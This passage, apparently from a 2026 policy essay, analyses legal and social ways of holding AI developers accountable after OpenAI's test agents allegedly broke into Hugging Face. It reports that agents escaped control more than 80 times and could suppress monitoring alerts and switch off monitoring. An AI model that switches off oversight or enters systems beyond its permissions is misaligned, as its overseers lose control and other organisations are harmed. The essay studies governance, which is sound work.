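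David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used those random choices in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). They compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales and no effect on whether companies survived. They estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 over five years.

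The study does not separate the effects of the visit, the advice and the threat of a fine. In an earlier study of nearly 7,000 factories, Wayne Gray and John Scholz (1993) found that injuries fell by 22 per cent after inspections that led to a penalty. Gray and John Mendeloff (2005) later found that this effect had almost vanished by the 1990s.

Workplace injuries are common, and a lower injury rate can hide a larger danger. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005, and US investigators concluded that managers had relied too much on that rate. An inspector at an AI developer should therefore look for weaknesses that could lead to a catastrophe, such as alerts that nobody reads, and give less weight to the number of minor incidents.

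### The enforcement ladder

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and use harsher measures only if a company does not respond. The regulator would move from a warning letter to a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, then suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. If the company began to cooperate, the regulator would ease off.

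They reason that companies have mixed motives. Fining managers who want to obey the law makes them resentful, while managers who only weigh costs and benefits will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The regulator can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with, so it starts with persuasion and gets tougher if they don't comply. Persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator could close it down.

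The table compares the ladder with what US states had done about OpenAI by November 2026. Not every step concerned the Hugging Face break-in.

| Step | Closest action against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and warning | State attorneys general wrote to the company in August |
| Formal investigation | Alabama opened one in August, and California issued subpoenas in the autumn |
| Civil penalty | California sued in November |
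| Criminal penalty | Florida is investigating ChatGPT's alleged role in a university shooting |
| Suspension of licence | There is no licence to suspend, but Florida asked a judge to restrict new models |
| Loss of licence | Nothing comparable |

On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Republican attorneys general also told Sam Altman to keep the company's records (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama then began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

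Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind a single regulator that could promise leniency in return for cooperation. No state official can promise OpenAI leniency from the others, so the company gains less by cooperating with any one of them. Escalating step by step also takes time. California sued about four months after the break-in, long enough for a developer to train another model. A regulator dealing with catastrophic risk must be able to start with the most severe measure when the danger is grave.

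### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, relies on two laws much older than frontier AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state claims that OpenAI broke it by misleading people about its safeguards and by allowing its agents into other organisations' systems. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California argues the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

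Only SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers could have made the act require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED reports that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That slightly overstates the exclusion, which covers only deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test may not have been designed to do that.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI will find it hard to deny what it has already reported, but other developers may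 decide to disclose less after seeing those reports used as evidence.

The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has given the state much less than it asked for, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The lawsuit should help settle this dispute, because the state can now ask a judge to order the company to produce records and witnesses.

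OpenAI has attracted more suits than its rivals, so its complaint that California singled it out is understandable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued the company in coordinated cases on 14 October. Those cases mainly concern ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, so they do not show that California treated similar safety failures differently. In September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

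Four nonprofits have sued five companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Its examples include a false report to Philadelphia's police and access to Georgia's vote count data behind a paywall, both of which it links to press reports about Anthropic's models. An order against all five would address the part of OpenAI's objection that matters most for safety, which is that if a court slows only one developer, customers and researchers may move to a rival that takes the same risks.

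No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK described the case. On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter but announced no ruling, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A final judgment could take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000. California's courts eventually accepted much of the claim, but the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

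### What the fines come to

California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court treated the 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, for a total of up to $400,000. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $200,000 in under three minutes.

The table compares this with the maximum penalties under three laws written for AI. It assumes 80 violations of each state law, although many of the 80 incidents may not have broken any of them.

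| Law | Maximum penalty | Total in this example | Time to take in that much at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $200,000 for one defendant | Under 3 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $80 million | About 18 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $238 million | About 2 days |
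| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

A fine set as a percentage of revenue usefully grows with the company. But a 10 per cent chance of a $1.2 billion fine costs a developer only $120 million on average, which would not deter it from releasing a model a month early if the early release were worth $200 million. At a 50 per cent chance, the same fine would cost $600 million on average, which would be enough to deter it.

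The California figure could also be much larger, because the Unfair Competition Law leaves courts to decide what counts as one violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If a court counted each person OpenAI misled about its safeguards as one violation, a million people would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would first have to prove that the statements were misleading, and the judge could still set a much lower penalty.

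### Court orders and surrendered profits

An injunction would probably do more for safety than a fine, because it could change how OpenAI tests its next model. A judge could order the company to isolate its agents, keep logs that the agents cannot alter, and let an outside monitor inspect the isolation and the logs. The monitor is essential because a judge cannot tell whether a test environment is secure. The requirements need to be this specific because an order to "test safely" would lead to years of argument about what the words mean.

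The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, a remedy called disgorgement, which could easily exceed the fines. At $40 billion a year, one day's revenue is about $110 million, so if unsafe testing brought a product to market even a few days early, the gain could be considerable. But one of the two models in the July test was unreleased, and a company that spends heavily on computing can claim it made no profit. The state would need to show how the unsafe tests led to later sales.

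Having to surrender profits is also a weak deterrent when detection is uncertain. Suppose a developer saves $30 million by leaving out a safeguard, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a court makes it repay that money. On average, it repays $6 million and keeps $24 million. To remove the incentive, the court would need to take more than $150 million, five times the gain. Disgorgement therefore works best when combined with inspections or a substantial penalty.

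### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT while hiding its dangers, especially those to children. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction that, while the case lasts, would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Among other restrictions, it would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from calling it safe or reliable.

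Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, uses warnings from OpenAI's own leaders against the company. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that his motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" that people will soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results. It also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can control them. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's argument that these leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

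This is a clever argument, but Altman and other technology leaders were calling for countries to work together on safety, and Florida's order would bind only one company. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed. Its spokesperson said the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. A court order would still matter, because OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

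Florida's legal reach looks limited because Uthmeier relies on a state law whose injunctions are "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge might be able to restrict what the company sells in Florida but not what it trains elsewhere. California is in a better position to seek an order covering training because the company and much of its staff are there.

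The case has also moved slowly. OpenAI tried to transfer it to federal court, but a federal judge had sent it back to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction only as a request. That pace would be far too slow if agents were already spreading through other people's networks.

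### Two proposals for a federal power

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give the federal government power to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of 14 September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

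Anthropic has shared a draft bill of its own with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of either:

- more than $1 billion in damage, or
- death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, which should help it act in time.

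The table compares these with Florida's request and with the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

| Proposal | Proof required | Who decides | Likely speed | Risk of political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's request | A "clear legal right" to the order, shown through likely success in the case | A state judge | Weeks or months | An elected official chooses the target |
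| Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, by a standard not yet published | The federal government, then a court if the developer objects | Fast, if the order applies before any court case | High if the standard is vague |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the threshold, from one of three causes | A federal judge, but only at the Commerce Department's request | Perhaps a day for a temporary order, longer if the judge wants a full hearing | The department could protect a favoured company by doing nothing |
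| FRONTIER Act | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary | Fast | One presidential appointee can stop a company |

A power to block releases would not have stopped the July break-in, because an unreleased model carried out most of it. Anthropic's draft covers a model's use as well as its release, which seems better, provided that "use" includes a developer's own tests. Florida's request goes furthest because it covers development. It would also put the burden of proof on OpenAI, which would have to satisfy an outsider before starting development. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous.

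Anthropic has an obvious interest in being hard to stop, but its thresholds are close to those in existing state laws, and a judge is a sensible check on a government that might act in anger. The list of causes is harder to defend because it seems to exclude a model that could help someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon, even if the weapon might kill thousands of people.

### How much proof to require

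Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs the developer and its customers $500 million. The delay is worth ordering if

q × L > $500 million,

where L is the size of the harm and q is the chance that the delay prevents it. For a $1 billion harm, q has to exceed 50 per cent, so it makes sense to ask whether the harm is more likely than not. For a $1 trillion harm, q only has to exceed 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000.

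Courts do not normally issue orders to prevent a harm that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that someone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A judge applying that test under Anthropic's draft could refuse to halt a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing the worst disaster in history. Congress would need to write a different test into the bill, one that requires a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

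A low standard of proof makes the power to block releases easier to misuse, though. Almost any frontier model might have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so an official could justify blocking any company he disliked. Uthmeier was campaigning for election in October, according to CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads*. Suing an unpopular company is good publicity for a candidate, but that does not show that his request was insincere. A president could likewise threaten a developer that criticised him or refused a government contract.

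The law could reduce this danger by allowing only a short halt on weak evidence. An agency might stop a model for 14 days on a credible warning from an evaluator, but it would need stronger evidence to persuade a judge to extend the order. It should publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous technical details, and apply the same test to every developer with a similar model. An agency can also misuse its power by failing to act, so if the Commerce Department ignored a serious warning, the evaluator who gave it should be able to ask a judge directly for a halt.

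### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency has begun an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Because the inquiry covers the industry, no company can easily claim to have been singled out. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook became subject to such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC can therefore obtain sums far above the state maximums, but its order did not prevent the violations.

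In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had built with customers' pictures without proper consent. A frontier developer might fear losing a model this way more than paying a fine. However, extending the remedy from misused data to unsafe testing would be a large step. Critics could also suspect the FTC of choosing its targets for political reasons, because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

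The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. Much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, it can start with informal talks, then demand documents, have experts evaluate the model and ask the developer for better safeguards. If these fail, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply.

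This fair procedure is slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a fine for conduct in the autumn of 2026 would come in late 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

The Commission's power to demand information could be useful much sooner. A developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model faces the same maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue as one that breaks the main rules. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion that answered with blog posts and redacted messages would risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion.

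## Pressure without legal force: publicity, staff, customers and investors

A customer can cancel a subscription in a minute and an engineer can resign the same day, while the European Commission might take two years to fine a developer. Customers and engineers also don't need legal powers or proof that would satisfy a court.

This kind of pressure can change a developer's decision only if people have reliable information about what the developer did, can compare it with what other developers did, and can cause a loss that the developer cares about.

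| Source of pressure | What the developer could lose | What people need to know | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and rating bodies | Standing with the public, recruits and legislators | Confirmed facts about incidents and safeguards | Every developer marked on the same criteria |
| Staff | People it cannot easily replace | Often available inside the company | Rivals' practices, which staff seldom see |
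| Customers | Sales | Usually only what the company or the press publishes | A safer rival whose product is as good |
| Investors | Cheap capital, and sometimes control of the board | The chance and cost of a serious accident | Which developers are likeliest to have one |

Pressure is usually weak if any of these is missing. Customers who know about a break-in but believe that every developer is equally careless have no reason to switch.

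### Publicising safety violations

The best evidence on publicity comes from US workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not make the cutoff public. A workplace fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, but the second was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this difference to study how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby.

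Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about a company's violations, other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His 2017 draft conservatively put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that publicity affected companies it did not name.

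Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, whether or not the workplace itself was unionized. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions when they already have some bargaining power. Johnson (2022) adds in later slides that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong.

AI developers differ from these workplaces in several ways. OSHA's press releases followed an official inspection, so readers could trust them and companies could not avoid them by keeping quiet. Developers usually hold the evidence about their own failures. The workers in Johnson's study also wanted protection for themselves, whereas most of the people a frontier model could harm are outsiders. But skilled AI engineers are scarce and have considerable bargaining power even without a union. Developers also watch one another closely, so news about one quickly reaches the rest.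 Anthropic's search of its own evaluation records, which it reported soon after OpenAI's disclosure, may be an example.

### Boycotts and shareholder votes

A typical boycott barely affects sales, according to the management scholar Brayden King in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research). People keep buying out of habit, and those who object most may never have been customers. Boycotts work mainly by damaging a company's reputation, and media coverage predicts success better than the number of people who join. In US boycotts from 1990 to 2005, companies were more likely to give in if their reputation or sales had already suffered, according to civilresistance.info's summary of King's study (*Brayden King*).

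CorpComms Magazine (2021) reports that about a quarter of boycotts that receive national media coverage win some concession. That figure excludes boycotts without such coverage, and a concession may be small.

Investors can sell their shares or use them to vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a theoretical model. Voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm to other people. An investor who owns a millionth of the company loses $100 if the safeguard passes, so she will vote for it even if she cares only a little about strangers. If she sells her shares instead, someone who doesn't care can buy them. When most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting but generally still fall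 short of the best outcome.

Shareholder votes matter less where a founder controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. A failed resolution can still have an effect. McDonald's shareholders rejected a 2011 proposal to replace foam cups, but the company began using paper ones in the United States within two years, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). Changing cups, however, costs much less than delaying a frontier model would.

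### Rating developers' safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

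| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

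Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause yet kept its C+ and first place. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. A ranking gives companies little reason to keep a promise if their closest rivals drop it too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

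Meta was the only company whose grade rose. It had published a more detailed safety framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so we cannot credit the index with much of that change. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer, which could change a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same.

The reviewers could see only what companies disclosed, and the institute admits that it must assume official reports are truthful. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs.

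The index also rewards agreement with the institute's own campaigns. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still be careful. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Separate scores for conduct and policy positions would still make the ratings easier to trust.

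### The Pentagon contract

In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI quickly accepted its own military contract. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

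A boycott called QuitGPT, which had begun partly over an OpenAI executive's political donations, grew rapidly. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Anthropic's Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). By 3 March, OpenAI was renegotiating its Pentagon contract to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

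The pressure very probably contributed, but staff, customers and journalists were all complaining at once, so nobody can say whose complaints mattered most. Conditions were unusually favourable because the contract was public, a rival had visibly refused similar terms, and that rival sold a good substitute. After the Hugging Face break-in, there was no such contrast between developers once Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar failures.

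Customers of AI companies leave easily, so joining a boycott takes little effort, but a company would struggle to tell it from ordinary turnover. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* cites a working paper, not yet peer reviewed, which estimates that providers keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying consumers for a year. At a steady rate, 6 to 13 per cent leave each month. Switching rises around major model releases, so a developer that delays a model for safety may lose more customers than one that has an accident.

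Many people would lose little by giving up chatbots. The median US adult would have accepted $11.40 to go without them for a month in March 2026, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?* The mean was $124.50, so some people value them far more and would probably be slow to join a boycott of every provider. Consumers also have no direct influence over business contracts.

### The employees' letter and resignations

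On 28 July, a week after OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. This is a milder request than the immediate slowdown some headlines described.

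According to a rough count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's signed the letter. No xAI employees signed it.

OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed this to the break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of a coordinated pause before the letter appeared, so the signatories were asking for something close to what their employers already said they wanted. The White House accord that followed in September covers internal controls and auditors, not tools for a slowdown. The letter has therefore had little visible effect.

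Staff can be much more powerful when they threaten to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees used their power to defeat the board that was supposed to hold him accountable. Many of them also expected to profit from an upcoming share sale.

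A resignation is more credible than a signature because the person gives up more. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety. Leike may have influenced that decision, but the company was also facing criticism over its exit contracts and had already disbanded his team. Resigning has a drawback for safety, because it removes a critic from the meetings where the company makes decisions.

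### OpenAI's restructuring and the stock market

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from its founding nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition says it was one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and that the investigation led to OpenAI's change of plan.

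The coalition deserves some credit, but Elon Musk was suing over the same plan and Meta had asked California to stop it. Only the attorneys general had the legal power that made OpenAI negotiate. The agreements they reached with OpenAI in October 2025 gave a safety committee at the nonprofit authority to halt a model's release. If the committee is independent enough to use that authority, it may matter more for catastrophic risk than anything the boycott achieved. The coalition doubts that OpenAI's board is independent, and in May 2026 it asked Bonta to review the foundation's governance and to have an outsider value the nonprofit's assets.

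A company that sells shares to the public has a legal duty to warn investors about its risks. Anthropic's warning about the limits of insurance came from a filing made under this duty. The duty is only to disclose the risk, and a clear warning can protect the company from lawsuits by investors who later lose money. It is unknown whether any investor has demanded a safeguard in response. Large pension funds have the strongest reason to demand one because they own shares in nearly every industry. A fund might gain $1 billion from a developer's early release and lose far more if the release damaged the rest of the economy.

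### Whether campaigners have a right to judge

The people who run ratings and boycotts are unelected, but they need no special authority to publish facts or stop buying a product. Still, bad publicity can hurt a company as much as a fine, without the company getting a hearing first. A fair rating body would apply the same criteria to everyone, let companies correct errors before publication, and name its funders.

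A campaign group's funding matters because a rival company could be paying for the campaign. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and other nonprofits that had criticised it, looking for links to Elon Musk. Encode denied that he funded it. It was legitimate to ask whether Musk funded these groups, but legal demands from such a large company can frighten small groups into silence. Voluntary disclosure of funders would avoid much of that. Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, although its reviewers gave his company xAI an F.

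Public attention is also uneven. QuitGPT concentrated on OpenAI, although Google and Meta had dropped their bans on military work and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that publishes its failures also gives critics more material than one that hides them. Campaigners can reduce this unfairness by counting non-disclosure against a company, as the index does when it marks companies down for publishing no safety framework.

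Harassment and violence against staff are indefensible. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. An attacker has no authority to punish anyone, gives the victim no hearing, and may hurt someone who had no say in the company's decisions. Believing that AI will kill everyone does not justify an attack. If it did, anyone with a frightening enough forecast could justify violence, and nobody could correct the forecast before they acted. Attacks would also give companies a reason to become more secretive, and could drive away the cautious employees whom safety depends on.

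The fact that protesters are unelected is a weak objection to lawful protest. King (2011) notes that people without access to conventional channels have often brought about social change. For people in countries with no frontier developer, a protest or boycott may be the only way to demand an explanation from one.

Protesters and other outside groups can also ask for a better forum. Lau and colleagues report that after the midterms the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

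## Combining the mechanisms and checking that they work

Proposals such as the Leadership Now Project's combine several mechanisms, and each mechanism affects how well the others work. For example, an incident report gives a court evidence, but the prospect of a lawsuit may make other companies slower to report incidents. A legislature that considers one mechanism at a time can easily miss these interactions.

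### Disclosures that become evidence

California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's disclosures. The suit cites OpenAI's reports of its incidents and a research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. The California Attorney General also quotes a warning from current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The Midas Project's allegation in February similarly involved a statement in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reports.

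There is no good evidence yet that the suit has made other developers publish less, and OpenAI disclosed a further incident two days after California sued. But a company can quietly drop a research project without outsiders ever knowing.

Compulsory reporting is the most direct remedy, because a developer then cannot protect itself by staying silent. The law can also limit how courts use the reports. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from admitting as evidence a company's mandatory report of a cyberattack or any document written solely to prepare it. Opponents in court can still obtain logs and messages that were not created for the report. A similar rule for AI would let engineers write a frank report within 72 hours without worrying about how a jury would read it.

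This protection would deprive victims of convenient evidence, so it is fair only if they can get the underlying records. California says OpenAI has given it very little information. A developer that withholds its logs should therefore lose the protection. The protection should not cover public promises about safety, since a state cannot prove deception without quoting them.

It is legitimate to use a company's published research to show that it knew of a danger, but this puts that company in a worse position than a rival that did not look for the danger. Courts could reduce the disadvantage by presuming that every frontier developer knows of a danger once any of them has published evidence of it.

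### Audits as a shield against lawsuits

Developers might volunteer for audits if passing one gave them a safe harbour, which is the idea behind the 2025 version of California's SB 813. But auditors make mistakes. Suppose four of ten developers are careless, and an audit passes every careful developer but catches only 60 per cent of the careless ones. On average 7.6 developers would pass, and 1.6 of them, about one in five, would be careless. If passing gave full immunity, the careless developers that passed would have less reason to improve than they had before the audit. Immunity would also make passing much more valuable to developers, which would increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

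A 2021 Connecticut law protects companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework from punitive damages after a data breach. They must still compensate victims, and they lose the protection if they were grossly negligent. A similar protection for frontier AI should also cover only the systems that the auditor examined, and end when the developer materially changes them. A developer that ignored a warning or hid an incident should not receive it.

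### Incident data for insurers and courts

Insurers need incident data to set premiums, and courts need it to decide what a developer should have foreseen. But insurers and courts can also discourage developers from producing this data. Liability policies commonly forbid the customer to admit responsibility without the insurer's consent, so a developer that promptly warns a victim may worry about losing its coverage. A law could state that a safety warning is not an admission of responsibility and that an insurer may not refuse a claim because the developer gave one.

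Premiums create a similar problem. If reporting a near miss adds $5 million to a developer's premium, the developer has a financial reason to hide it. Insurers could instead base premiums on what inspections find, and charge more for incidents that the developer failed to report.

Settlements can also keep useful facts from other insurers and courts. A victim is entitled to settle, and may need the money quickly, but the regulator should still receive the technical facts. It could then pass them to every insurer and developer without revealing what the victim was paid.

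### Developers the law cannot reach

Even a well-designed combination of mechanisms can miss some developers. The EU can make a foreign company follow its rules as a condition of selling in Europe, and the United States can restrict access to its chips and cloud computing. Neither has much influence over a foreign developer that trains on its own computers and sells only in its own country.

Openly released models are hard to regulate even when the developer is within the regulator's jurisdiction. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so the last good opportunity to intervene is before release. Revenue thresholds can also exempt the developers of these models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would apply only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from offering the system in the previous year, according to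 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also sets a threshold of $100 million of computing, but a company could spend far more than that and still be exempt if it gave the model away.

Slowing one developer may also achieve little if its rivals continue, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same argument about countries, but add that rivals have verified each other's compliance before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's missile inspectors under a 1987 treaty. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though large data centres are hard to hide.

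These limits do little to justify inaction at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company testing models in its own facilities, where American law applies fully. The limits matter more for measures that only slow the developers a country can regulate. Requiring a developer to isolate its agents makes people safer even if nobody abroad does the same, but the benefit of delaying a release depends much more on what rivals do.

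### Whether rivals may cooperate

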